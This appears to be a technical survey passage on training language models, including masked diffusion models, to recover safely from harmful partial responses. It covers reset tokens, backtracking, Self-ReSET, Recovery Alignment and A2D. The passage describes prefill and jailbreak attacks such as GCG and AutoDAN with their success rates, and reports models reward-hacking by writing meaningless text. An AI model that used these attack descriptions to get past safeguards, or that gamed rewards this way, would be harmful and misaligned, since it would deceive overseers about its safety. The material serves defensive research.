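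Their defence trains on the hardest of these cases. For each harmful request, it cuts a refusal at 32 random points and adds the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each one. It then gives each of the resulting states τ a score:

$$\Phi(\tau) = H(\tau) - R(\tau)$$

H is the average log-probability per token of the harmful answer's continuation, and R is the same quantity for the most likely of four stock refusals. The model is most likely to continue the harmful answer from the state with the highest score. It learns to write the refusal from that state, and an equal share of the training uses harmless requests.

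The table gives each attack's success rate against three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one trained on ordinary refusals, one on recovery examples in the style of Qi and colleagues, and one on these worst cases.

| Training | 25 harmful tokens inside a refusal | 100 inside a refusal | Opening of 25 harmful tokens | Opening of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
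| Recovery examples | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Worst cases | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training on recovery examples that contain only harmful openings also gives partial protection against harmful text in the middle of a refusal. Worst-case training closes most of the remaining gap but adds no protection against harmful openings. On Gemma-2-9b-it, more attacks with harmful openings succeeded after worst-case training (13.8% to 29.2%) than after training on plain recovery examples (7.1% to 22.6%). Both kinds of training used exactly 50 harmful tokens, and both were much less effective against openings of 100 tokens.

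These figures come from a rule that checked the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so a model that wrote a stock apology and then the harmful answer would count as safe. Lyu and colleagues also ran standard attacks from the HarmBench test suite, scored by HarmBench's own judge. The success rate of one attack, GCG, fell from 34.5% on the original model to 2.5% after worst-case training. They didn't compare this result with training on plain recovery examples, so it doesn't show whether using worst cases helped.

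### Letting the model withdraw text

With recovery examples alone, the harmful opening stays in the response, where the user can read it. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) addressed this by adding a special reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the software shows the user only the text that follows it. The earlier text stays in the model's input, where it may help the model write a safer response.

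Training has two stages. In the first, the model is trained to write the reset token and a safe response after an unsafe opening. A safety classifier picks openings long enough to be recognisably unsafe. The second stage uses DPO on pairs of responses. In some pairs, the better response starts unsafely, resets and ends safely, while the worse one completes the harmful answer. In others, the better response is a safe answer and the worse one is a needless reset followed by an unsafe answer.

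Supervised fine-tuning achieved little by itself. Llama-3-8B used the reset token in 0.2% of its responses to harmful requests after this stage, and in 49.9% after DPO. After DPO, 1.5% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for a model that had the same training without resets. (The abstract gives 6.1% instead of 5.2%, but the results table lists 6.1% as the rate for the smaller Gemma-2-2B after reset training, down from 10.8%.) The model resets far more often than a 5.2% unsafe rate would require, and Zhang and colleagues infer that it often discards safe text. On harmful requests, resets delayed the first useful word by about a second and cut useful output per second by about 12%. On ordinary requests, the model almost never reset.

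Resets help most when the attacker gets several tries. With ten random samples per request, the ordinary Llama model produced at least one unsafe response to 66% of requests, compared with 16% for the reset model. Attacks that used a harmful opening succeeded 85.0% of the time against the ordinary model and 2.6% against the reset model. An attack that Zhang and colleagues designed to suppress the reset token and produce a harmful answer succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 73.0% against the ordinary model. They assumed that attackers can't write the reset token themselves or change its probability directly, which is reasonable for a company's interface but not for a model running on the attacker's own computer.

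AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the request into a long and persuasive prompt, succeeded more often than any of these, at 37.0%. The model reset in 84.5% of all AutoDAN cases. Even if the other 15.5% all ended in harmful answers, the model still gave a harmful answer after resetting in at least 21.5% of cases, since a reset discards the response but leaves the prompt in place.

A full reset also discards the useful parts of a long answer that contains one offensive sentence. Sel and colleagues built BSAFE for that situation. The model marks the start of a correction, repeats the passage to be removed, marks the start of the replacement, and writes a safe version before continuing. They tested Gemma 2 9B on 100 responses in which harmful text appeared partway through. The ordinary instruction-tuned model continued harmfully in 52% of cases, a model with resets in 45%, and BSAFE in 9%. The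 test responses had the same form as BSAFE's training data, which gave it an advantage over resets.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained on BSAFE-style data with an ordinary one on real chat requests, and a judge preferred the ordinary model's answers 71.8% of the time. This contradicts the earlier study by Sel and colleagues, who had inferred that BSAFE did not harm the model's usefulness because its scores on two maths tests hardly changed. The training answers had been generic and rather poor. When the new study instead inserted harmful passages into good answers, the judge preferred each model roughly equally often.

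It also replaced the repeated passage with a single command to go back x tokens. The software removes that many tokens from what the user sees, and the model continues from there. As with the reset token, the removed text stays in the model's input. After supervised training on 300,000 examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which a second language model checks each response and gives one of these rewards:

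| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe response without going back | +1.0 |
| Removed harmful text and continued well | +1.0 |
| Removed harmful text but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Removed text that was not harmful | −0.5 |
| Left harmful text in the response | −1.0 |

The top two rewards are equal, so the model loses no reward by writing something harmful, provided it removes the harmful text and continues well. This reward scheme suits an operator whose software holds back the latest words until they are safe to show, but it would be a poor choice where users see each word immediately.

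On harmful chat requests, models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families gave harmful answers 1% to 2% of the time after this training, compared with 14% to 17% after the supervised stage alone and 24% to 28% after ordinary instruction tuning. For harmful text inserted mid-response, the supervised stage was enough, and reinforcement learning added no measurable benefit. When Sel and colleagues blocked the backtracking command in a trained model, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 18%. The rate was 22% after reinforcement learning without backtracking. Nearly all of the protection therefore comes from the model's ability to remove harmful text rather than from being less likely to write it.

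### Recovery inside chains of reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives them more room both to go wrong and to recover. They are very sensitive to how the reasoning starts. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of reasoning from a small, unsafe model and had larger models continue from there. The share of safe answers from a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. Openings from the 32-billion-parameter model raised a 7-billion-parameter model's share from 35.9% to 63.6%.

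RECAP is a reinforcement learning method that starts the model's response with flawed reasoning. It pairs harmful requests with unsafe reasoning taken from another model, and harmless requests with reasoning that favours refusal. The reward depends on the final answer, so the model has to depart from this opening in both cases. Compared with the same reinforcement learning without flawed openings, RECAP improved scores by 12.3% on plain harmful requests, 21.0% on jailbreaks and 7.8% on harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

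RECAP's openings stay the same throughout training, although the model changes. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) explains why that might matter. Training on fixed responses adjusts the model's predictions only along those responses, so two models could have the same training loss even if only one of them recovers from some other compliant opening. Tests by Qi and Lyu and their colleagues found that recovery does spread to some openings the model never trained on, but the training loss doesn't guarantee how far it will spread.

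*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on its own mistakes and, despite its name, uses no reset token. As the model responds to training requests, a separate guard model labels each token of its reasoning as safe or unsafe. If two tokens in a row are unsafe, the software cuts the reasoning at the first of them and stores the opening. The store holds 256 openings and drops the oldest when full, so the openings stay current as the model improves. Later rounds of training begin from these openings. The model gets a reward of 1 for a safe answer to a harmful request or a helpful answer to a harmless one, and 0 otherwise.

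The reinforcement learning algorithm, DAPO, helps to explain why the starting point matters. It generates a group of 16 responses from each starting point and compares each reward R_i with the group's average:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive value more probable. If all 16 responses get the same reward, there is nothing to compare, so training drops the group. A model that always refuses a plain harmful request therefore learns nothing more from it. The model can learn more from an opening where it only sometimes recovers, because the rewards then differ.

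Zhang and colleagues tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of safe answers for two of them. The "Jailbreaks" column uses requests from the WildJailbreak test set. In the other columns, each model starts from unsafe reasoning that the models had produced themselves, either the first 50 tokens or all of it.

| Training | DS-Qwen-7B: jailbreaks | First 50 tokens | All | Qwen3-8B: jailbreaks | First 50 tokens | All |
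|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 48.1% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 56.0% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| DAPO | 70.5% | 31.3% | 11.5% | 82.8% | 56.6% | 40.6% |
| RECAP | 74.9% | 38.9% | 14.5% | 80.2% | 60.4% | 40.6% |
| Self-ReSET | 91.3% | 74.8% | 39.7% | 95.1% | 87.7% | 81.1% |

With Qwen3-8B, RECAP's fixed openings were hardly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, while Self-ReSET did much better than both. On the third model, DS-Llama-8B, RECAP and Self-ReSET were much closer on jailbreaks, at 93.0% and 94.6%. Every reinforcement learning method did well on plain harmful requests, and Self-ReSET had no consistent advantage there. Self-ReSET refused few harmless requests and left maths scores about the same.

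These results favour training on the model's own mistakes, but they don't show why it works better. Zhang and colleagues had to rebuild RECAP because its code was not yet public. Their version took its unsafe openings from DS-Qwen-7B, so when they trained DS-Qwen-7B, the fixed openings came from an earlier copy of the same model. Self-ReSET still beat it by 16 points on jailbreaks, and text from a different model can't explain that gap. Self-ReSET may have done better because it refreshes the openings as the model changes, or because it cuts them where the reasoning first turns unsafe, while the RECAP openings always ran to 500 tokens.

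The method also depends on its guard model, because mistakes the guard fails to flag never enter the store. In a check on 2,935 partial chains of reasoning, 94.2% of those the guard flagged were unsafe, but it missed 904 unsafe ones.

A model's own mistakes may also be the wrong ones to train on if an attacker can write part of the response, because the attacker can choose a state that the model would never reach by itself. Zhang and colleagues ran one such test, in which reasoning written by someone else gradually leads the model to comply. After training on its own mistakes with Self-ReSET, DS-Qwen-7B gave safe answers 23.5% of the time and DS-Llama-8B 37%, compared with 2.0% and 10.5% with RECAP. Self-ReSET therefore helped against unfamiliar mistakes, but the attack still succeeded most of the time.

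### What carries over to diffusion models

The basic approach of putting harmful text into the response during training and teaching the model to end safely also applies to diffusion models. The details don't transfer, because all of these left-to-right methods rely on the harmful text coming before whatever the model writes next.

When a left-to-right model has written four tokens of a given 128-token harmful answer, they are always the first four. A masked diffusion model can commit four tokens in any of 10,668,000 combinations of positions. Training can cover only a tiny sample of these combinations, so it relies more on the model generalising from the ones it has practised.

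A left-to-right model can recover by appending the same refusal to any harmful opening, since the space after it is always free. In a diffusion model, committed words may already occupy the positions where the refusal would go, and the model then has to write something safe that makes sense around them. This makes a fixed refusal an awkward training target for diffusion models, so Recovery Alignment instead rewards any ending that is safe and useful.

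Harmful text on both sides of a blank can also influence how a model fills it. Mo and colleagues found that when misleading text already followed the blanks, adding compliant text before them made every model they tested give harmful answers more often.

A standard diffusion model also cannot withdraw text. Going back x tokens works in a left-to-right model because the newest tokens are at the end of the response, but a diffusion model's newest tokens may be anywhere, and removing them would leave gaps. The natural equivalent is to mask committed tokens again, as *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does, which requires a different decoder.

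Lyu and colleagues' argument about gradients would also need changing. Diffusion training hides words at random, so the model often has to predict the end of a refusal without seeing its beginning, and late positions are not always easy to predict. Prediction does become easy in the last filling-in steps, when most of the refusal is visible. If the argument carries over, safety training should be shallow in steps rather than in positions, as Jeung and colleagues measured in LLaDA.

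The better choice between fixed and self-generated harmful states may also be different for diffusion models. A safety-trained diffusion model rarely enters contaminated states by itself, so it would supply few to train on. An attacker who can place tokens anywhere in the response isn't limited to those states, so training against that attacker probably has to start from harmful text the model didn't generate.

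## Recovery Alignment: rewarding safe endings from harmful states

Recovery Alignment (RA) trains a diffusion model to recover from harmful intermediate states, which ordinary safety training leaves out. Yamabe and Sakuma give the model a harmful answer with most of its words masked, let it fill in the blanks, and reward it when the finished text is safe and useful.

### The objective

Take a harmful request q and a complete harmful response r, and pick an intervention step t. Re-masking r to the level it would have at that step gives a contaminated state, r_t. With 128 positions and 128 denoising steps, the state at step 16 has about 16 visible tokens from the harmful answer and 112 blanks. The model fills the blanks just as it would in normal use, and the reward model R gives the finished text r̂ a single score. RA adjusts the network's weights θ to make the average score as high as possible:

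$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(q,r)}\;\mathbb{E}_{r_t\sim m_t(\cdot\mid r)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat r\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,\,r_t)}\big[R(q,\hat r)\big]$$

Here m_t is the random re-masking, and p_θ is the whole denoising process from step t to the end. The averages are over the training pairs, the set of tokens that stay visible, and the model's random choices.

At t = 0 every position is masked, so the formula no longer depends on the harmful response and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning from a blank response. Yamabe and Sakuma also trained this version for comparison, and it left most of the priming vulnerability in place.

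Ordinary training can make harmful answers rare just by keeping the model out of contaminated states. Under RA, once the schedule has moved past step 0, every harmful example starts in a contaminated state, so the model can raise its reward only by reaching a better final answer from that state.

The model may refuse, give a warning, or write something harmless that happens to use the visible words, since the objective does not specify refusal. The reward model's scores determine which of these is best.

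### One training step

Each of the 2,500 training steps goes like this:

1. Look up the intervention step t, which rises slowly over the course of training.
2. Draw a batch of eight request–response pairs from the training data.
3. Re-mask each response to the level of step t, as in the tests that exposed the priming vulnerability.
4. Let the current model fill in the blanks, one denoising step at a time, until none remain.
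5. Have the reward model score each finished response together with its request.
6. Compare each score with the others in its group to get an advantage, which is positive for better-than-average responses.
7. Change the weights to make the responses with positive advantages more probable and the others less so.

The pairs come from a version of BeaverTails that has about 30,000 of them. Some are harmless, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. In a harmless pair, the visible words come from an acceptable answer, and the model is rewarded for completing it. Training uses eight pairs per step for 2,500 steps, or 20,000 pairs in total, which is less than one pass through the data. The model therefore seldom sees the same harmful answer twice and has to learn something general about recovering.

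Yamabe and Sakuma used an off-the-shelf reward model without further training. It is based on DeBERTaV3, a language model much smaller than LLaDA, and it outputs a single score that has to reflect both safety and usefulness.

Recovery Alignment trains low-rank adapters instead of changing all of the diffusion model's weights. An adapter leaves a large weight matrix W fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. With the rank of 16 used here, the two thin matrices have 131,072 entries in total, or 0.8% as many. Switching the adapters off restores the original model, which is needed for comparison in the training loss.

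### Scoring a response against its group

RA uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to turn scores into weight changes. For each response, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, as does DAPO, the algorithm used in Self-ReSET. RA uses groups of six responses.

Yamabe and Sakuma's pseudocode shows one response per request and compares rewards across the whole batch. Taken literally, this would credit the model for getting an easy request, since harmless requests should score higher on average than harmful ones. But their settings list a group size of six, and they describe generating several candidates at each step, so their code presumably compares six responses to the same request.

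Suppose the request is for an email that tricks people into giving up their bank password. Training has reached t = 16, so 16 tokens of a scam email are visible. One stretch of the response might look like this:

□ □ □ □ □ □ □ your account □ □ □ link □ □ □ □ □

The model now completes the response six times. The versions differ because it samples at a temperature of 0.7 and randomly chooses which words to keep. The rewards below are invented but similar in size to Yamabe and Sakuma's average rewards.

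| What the model writes around the visible words | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| I won't write that message. If your account alert has a link, don't click it. | 1 | +1.73 |
| Sorry, I can't help with that your account request. I link can't do this. | 0 | +0.87 |
| Vague remarks about banking by email | −1 | 0 |
| The scam email (three of the six responses) | −2 each | −0.87 each |

The average reward is −1 and the standard deviation is 1.15, so the best response gets an advantage of 2 / 1.15, or 1.73. Training makes the warning and the clumsy refusal more probable and the scam email less probable. It doesn't change the probability of the vague remarks.

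The comparison within a group also deals with an awkward feature of RA. The reward model gets only the request and the finished text, with no record of which words the model wrote and which came from the harmful answer. A perfect recovery can therefore lose points for words that the model had no power to change. If all six responses start from the same visible words, those words lower all six rewards by roughly the same amount, and subtracting the average removes most of the effect. (Yamabe and Sakuma don't specify whether the six share one set of visible words or each get their own. With separate sets, some responses would score well just because their visible words happened to be innocuous.)

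### Limits on each update

The advantages enter the following loss, which training minimises. N is the number of responses:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min\big[\rho_iA_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_i\big]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A_i is a response's advantage, and ρ_i is its probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The ratio starts at 1. If the scam warning becomes 10% more probable, its ratio is 1.1 and its term in the sum grows from 1.73 to 1.90. Clipping stops this growth at a ratio of 1.2, so raising the probability further brings no gain. For a response with a negative advantage, the gain from lowering its probability stops once the ratio falls to 0.8. Clipping does not apply when a response with a positive advantage becomes less probable or one with a negative advantage becomes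 more probable, so the loss still corrects those changes in full.

Clipping limits how much one batch can change the model. It only has an effect if training makes several updates on the same batch, because the ratio is exactly 1 at the first update. Yamabe and Sakuma's pseudocode allows several updates, but their list of settings doesn't give the number. If there are several, the limit is strict, because the pseudocode applies the ratio to the whole response. With 112 newly written tokens, the ratio reaches 1.2 when the average token becomes just 0.16% more probable.

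The last term penalizes drift from the original model. It is the KL divergence between the model in training and a frozen copy from before RA, the same measure used earlier to compare aligned and base models. The penalty should preserve fluency and general knowledge, which the reward model may not measure well. Its weight β is only 0.01, so a divergence of 10 adds 0.1 to the loss.

### A shortcut for the probability of a response

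Computing the ratio ρ requires the probability that the model would turn this contaminated state into this finished response. As with any response from a masked diffusion model, this probability cannot feasibly be computed exactly. Here, the model can fill the 112 blanks in 112! orders, or about 2 × 10¹⁸². Even a single order takes 112 passes through the network, and training would need gradients through each one.

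Yamabe and Sakuma use the probability that the mask predictor would assign if it had to fill every blank at once:

$$\log p_\theta(\hat r\mid q,r_t)\;\approx\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{blanks of }r_t}\log\pi_\theta(\hat r^{\,i}\mid q,r_t)$$

In one pass, the predictor takes the contaminated state as input and assigns a probability to each word that the model eventually wrote there. The logarithms of these probabilities are then added up.

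The shortcut of multiplying each blank's separate probability is exact when the blanks don't depend on one another. Two independent words with a probability of 0.1 each have a joint probability of 0.01, whether the model fills them together or in turn. But words in a sentence usually do depend on one another. If two blanks should hold the name of a city, and New York and Los Angeles are equally likely, a model that fills one blank at a time writes "New York" about half the time, because "York" is almost certain once "New" is in place. The shortcut multiplies one half by one half and gives a quarter. It also gives a quarter to "New Angeles", which the model would almost never write. The shortcut's estimate can therefore be too low or too high, and over a hundred blanks it may be off by many orders of magnitude.

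The loss depends only on how this probability changes as the weights change. If the shortcut is wrong by about the same factor before and after a small update, the error cancels in the ratio. This seems plausible but isn't guaranteed, and Yamabe and Sakuma don't report training RA with a more accurate estimate. Their nearest evidence comes from attacks that use the model's gradients to tune the wording of a request. On LLaDA Instruct, attacks using the one-step probability succeeded 58.0% of the time, against 20.0% when averaging over random maskings, and took about a twentieth of the time. But an attack can succeed with a rough estimate as long as it finds one request that works, so this is weak evidence about how well the shortcut works for training.

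The shortcut also means that the loss only uses predictions the model makes from the contaminated state, when all the visible words come from the harmful answer. A few denoising steps later in generation, the response is a mixture of harmful words and the start of a recovery, but the loss never uses the model's predictions from these mixed states.

This may not matter much, because RA does train the predictions the model uses to commit its first new word, and Wang and colleagues found that safe words make further safe words more likely. But if the recovery fails halfway, the loss does not train the model to repair it from that point.

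### Raising the number of harmful tokens

A state with more harmful tokens gives practice against stronger attacks, but it is also harder to recover from. RA therefore starts with easy states and raises the intervention step in a straight line. At training step s out of S, the intervention step is

$$t=\Big\lfloor t_{\min}+\frac{s}{S}\,(t_{\max}-t_{\min})\Big\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. Yamabe and Sakuma don't state the range from t_min to t_max that they used for their main results, so anyone repeating the work would have to look for it in the code they released. With a range of 0 to 32, chosen here only as an example, training would go as follows:

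| Training step | Intervention step | Harmful tokens visible | Blanks for the model to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 128 |
| 500 | 6 | 6 | 122 |
| 1,250 | 16 | 16 | 112 |
| 2,000 | 25 | 25 | 103 |
| 2,500 | 32 | 32 | 96 |

Each intervention step lasts about 78 training steps. Because of rounding, the model trains at the maximum only in the last training step.

Yamabe and Sakuma compared this linear schedule with two others, testing the trained models with an intervention at step 16. A uniform schedule, which picks the intervention step at random from the whole range, also worked, but consistently less well than the linear one. A constant schedule, which always uses t_max, failed to make the models robust. If t_max was small, training never included the harder states, and if it was large, the models couldn't learn from them.

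The linear and uniform schedules give the model almost the same mixture of easy and hard states, so the difference in their results has to come from the order. Yamabe and Sakuma see this as support for starting with easy cases, and that may be right. The difference could also come from ending with the hardest cases. Under the linear schedule, the model spends hundreds of training steps just before the test on states at least as bad as the test states (as long as t_max is well above 16). A schedule that put the easy and medium states in random order and left the hardest for last would help separate the two explanations.

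They also tried maximums of 2, 4, 16, 32, 64 and 96 on all three models. A higher maximum made the models more robust, up to a point.

In all of these states, training scatters the harmful tokens at random over the response. There are about 9 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 16 positions out of 128, and only one of them puts the visible tokens in the first 16 positions. RA will practically never train on a solid block of harmful text at the start, where Wang and colleagues found compliant phrases most dangerous, so any protection against such a block has to come from generalisation.

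### When the starting states are too hard

When the maximum was too high, training became unstable and the models started to write meaningless text. Yamabe and Sakuma call this reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists reward hacking among the drawbacks of reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the reward model only approximates what people want and training can exploit its flaws.

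One might expect the meaningless text to have earned high rewards. Yamabe and Sakuma don't report its scores, but their reward curves point the other way, with lower average rewards for higher maximums in all three models. This is compatible with reward hacking because GRPO looks only at differences within a group. Suppose that the state is so contaminated that every response scores close to −4:

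| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless text | −3.90 | +1.73 |
| Slightly garbled harmful answer | −3.95 | +0.87 |
| Harmful answer with a mistake in it | −4.00 | 0 |
| Fluent harmful answer (three of the six) | −4.05 each | −0.87 each |

These advantages are exactly the same as in the scam email example, although the rewards now differ by at most 0.15 instead of 3. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference in scale. The meaningless text therefore only has to score slightly higher than the other five responses for training to encourage it as strongly as it encouraged the scam warning.

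The numbers are invented, but the magnification follows from the formula. This is a bigger problem because the reward model was probably trained on few half-overwritten harmful answers, so small differences between its scores for them may be mostly noise. RA's light drift penalty also does little to limit how far the model changes in response.

Methods with a pass-or-fail reward, such as Self-ReSET, have a different problem when all the responses in a group are equally unsafe, because the model learns nothing from them. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) studies this problem, called advantage collapse, in left-to-right reasoning models. Three general remedies did not lower the average rate of safety errors compared with plain GRPO. Combining a way to recover the safety signal with separate treatment of safety and usefulness did help. RA puts safety and usefulness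 into a single score, so separating them might be worth trying.

With a maximum of 96, the last training states have three quarters of a harmful answer in place and 32 blanks left. It is hard to see how the model could fill those blanks to make the whole text safe and sensible. Spoiling the answer may be the best ending available, in which case the reward model was right to score it higher. But the model may then learn to spoil answers even in states from which it could have recovered properly.

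Meaningless text also makes it harder to compare the maximums, because a model that writes gibberish will look robust. Yamabe and Sakuma don't report at which maximum the meaningless text began or how much of it there was, so some of the apparent benefit of the higher maximums could come from broken responses. Measuring fluency alongside the attack success rate would settle this.

The reward curves are a poor guide to progress for other reasons too. During training, they rose for MMaDA but stayed roughly flat for LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5. Those two models probably improved while the states got harder to recover from, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Yamabe and Sakuma instead attribute the flat curves to the models being fairly safe already, with little room to improve, but LLaDA initially gave harmful answers 89% of the time after an intervention at step 16. Having more visible harmful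 words also lowers the reward, even if the model recovers as well as possible.

One way to guard against reward hacking is to balance the reward against the diversity and naturalness of the output. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) proposes a method that tries to do this, and points out that GRPO-based methods for diffusion models mainly pursue a higher reward and do little to prevent over-optimisation. It tests the method on discrete diffusion models and on the continuous kind used for images. It is an open question whether this would allow RA to use a higher maximum. A simpler precaution is to keep the maximum low enough that a sensible safe ending still exists.

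### What a recovered response looks like

A recovered response still contains the harmful answer's visible words, because the decoder in Yamabe and Sakuma's experiments never changes a committed token. The slides for their conference talk illustrate RA with a response whose opening word of agreement is replaced by an apology, leaving a clean refusal, which this decoder can't produce. A diagram in the paper more accurately shows the inserted word remaining in the middle of the final refusal, where it makes no grammatical sense.

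How much this matters depends on how many tokens are visible and whether they form phrases. If t tokens are visible at random positions in a response of L tokens, the average number of neighbouring pairs among them is t(t − 1)/L. For 128 positions, this gives:

| Intervention step | Share of the response already fixed | Neighbouring pairs of fixed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 0.1 |
| 16 | 12.5% | 1.9 |
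| 32 | 25% | 7.8 |
| 64 | 50% | 31.5 |
| 96 | 75% | 71.3 |

At step 16, the reader sees 16 scattered words, with perhaps two pairs that belong together. These usually reveal very little, but a single word can be enough if it names the one ingredient or tool the reader was missing. By step 64, half of the harmful answer is visible, and a determined reader could probably guess much of the rest. Training cannot change this while the tokens stay committed.

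Yamabe and Sakuma similarly consider it practically impossible to write a safe response that fits so many fixed words at step 32. That may explain why RA's protection weakens sharply between steps 16 and 32, where LLaDA's rate of harmful answers rises from 8% to 51%.

In the main results, a response counts as safe if GPT-4o grades it 1 or 2 on a five-point scale. A response gets a 1 if it declines or steers the conversation towards something acceptable, and a 2 if it gives a warning or keeps to general information with nothing clearly objectionable. Responses that engage with the request without any precautions get at least a 3 and count as harmful. Both of the better endings in the scam email example would therefore count as safe, though a user would find one helpful and the other baffling. The scale has no separate grade for nonsense, which presumably gets a low grade too.

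The attack success rate doesn't distinguish between a model that has learned to work the harmful words into a sensible warning and one that repeats an apology around them until the text is useless. The reward model should score the warning higher, since it measures usefulness as well as safety, but to find out which behaviour the model learned, one would have to read the responses or grade their quality separately.

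One advantage of having the reward model score the whole response is that a refusal at the top shouldn't get a high reward if harmful instructions follow.

### Preference pairs instead of rewards

Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that a supervised version of RA, similar to DPO, should also be possible and might take less time without losing robustness. They didn't build one, citing the cost of the data.

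They don't spell out a loss, but the natural version would compare a better response r⁺ with a worse one r⁻ from the same contaminated state:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r^+\mid q,r_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r^+\mid q,r_t)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r^-\mid q,r_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r^-\mid q,r_t)}\right)$$

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss could use the same one-step shortcut for the probabilities.

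The worse response takes no extra work to write, because it can be the harmful answer that the visible tokens came from, which already has them in the right positions. The better response has to be safe, make sense, and contain all of those tokens in the same positions. In the scam email example, this means writing a decent warning with "your" as the eighth word, "account" as the ninth, "link" as the thirteenth, and thirteen more fixed words elsewhere. A person could do this, but not quickly.

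The warning would also fit only one set of visible tokens, and would no longer fit if re-masking kept a different 16 words of the same harmful answer. A diffusion model would therefore need a new safe response for each state, whereas a left-to-right model can reuse one refusal after any harmful opening.

A model could produce the pairs instead. RA already generates and scores several endings from each contaminated state, so one could run that procedure once, keep the best and worst ending from each group, and train on the stored pairs. Every ending would automatically fit its state. But this can only work where the original model sometimes recovers. After an intervention at step 16, LLaDA gives a safe answer about 11% of the time, so roughly half of all groups of six would contain no safe ending.

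Stored pairs also limit what the model can learn. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* notes that the quality of the data collected beforehand often limits DPO's results. For recovery, the limit would be the best endings the model could write before any recovery training. RA avoids this because each training step uses the current model, so an ending the model rarely produced at the start can become common enough to reward by the time training reaches the harder states. Generating new pairs every few hundred training steps would give the same benefit, but it would use some of the computing time that the supervised version was supposed to save.

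## Training the model to stop, or to refuse mid-response

Recovery Alignment is hard mainly because the model has to write safe, sensible text around harmful words it can't remove. A2D (Any-Order, Any-Step Defense) trains the model on a much simpler task, filling every remaining blank in a harmful response with the end-of-text token. MOSA (Middle-tOken Safety Alignment) trains the model to put a stock refusal in the middle of its response.

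### How A2D trains the model

A2D keeps the ordinary fill-in-the-blank training and changes only what counts as the right answer. Each training step goes like this:

1. Draw a request x and a response y from a mixture of harmful and safe examples.
2. Draw a masking rate λ evenly between a small minimum and 1, and mask each token of the response with that probability. Call the result z.
3. If the response is harmful, make end-of-text the right answer at every masked position. Otherwise, the right answer is the original token.
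4. Adjust the weights to make the right answers more probable.

The loss is the usual one with new targets y*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[z^i=\text{mask}]\,\log p_\theta(y_*^i\mid x,z)\right]$$

Suppose that a response in the harmful set is a scam email, and that three words in one line get masked:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Original line | Your account is locked . Click here to unlock it . |
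| What the model receives | Your □ is locked . □ here to □ it . |
| Ordinary target | Your account is locked . Click here to unlock it . |
| A2D's target | Your (end) is locked . (end) here to (end) it . |

The visible words are only input, so the model doesn't learn to write scam emails. If the same line came from a guide to spotting scams, the targets would be the original words, so the model has to use the request and the rest of the response to tell the two cases apart. The A2D algorithm changes the target for every masked token in a harmful response, even "to" and the full stops, so nobody has to mark which words are dangerous. Jeung and colleagues nevertheless describe A2D as replacing harmful spans.

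The safe examples, called the retain set, include harmless requests with ordinary answers and harmful requests with safe answers. Because of the second kind, training teaches the model to fill a blank response to a harmful request with either a row of stop tokens or a written refusal.

The dataset has 30,000 examples according to the main text, but the appendix lists only the 3,021 in the test portion of BeaverTails, with 1,733 in the harmful set and 1,288 in the retain set. If the appendix is right, ten passes in batches of 16 take about 1,900 updates.

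### Why random masking covers every step and order

With λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1, every possible number of visible tokens is equally likely. For a response of L tokens, the chance that exactly k stay visible is

$$\int_0^1\binom{L}{k}(1-\lambda)^k\lambda^{L-k}\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{L+1}$$

A2D thus trains on contaminated states from every stage of generation. With 128-token responses, about three quarters of the harmful examples have more than 32 harmful tokens visible. Such states leave little room for a sensible ending in RA, but a model can still stop at any of them.

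Random masking also favours no decoding order. Left-to-right decoding puts the visible tokens in a block at the start of the response, and right-to-left decoding puts them at the end. For a given number of visible tokens, A2D is as likely to train on either of these arrangements as on any other. Like RA, A2D relies on generalisation to handle arrangements not seen in training, but the correct output is the same in every arrangement, so the model only has to detect that the response is harmful.

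Jeung and colleagues repeated their KL divergence test on LLaDA 1.5 after A2D training. This time, the aligned model's predictions stayed far from the base model's throughout the harmful response, whether the order was left-to-right, confidence-based or random.

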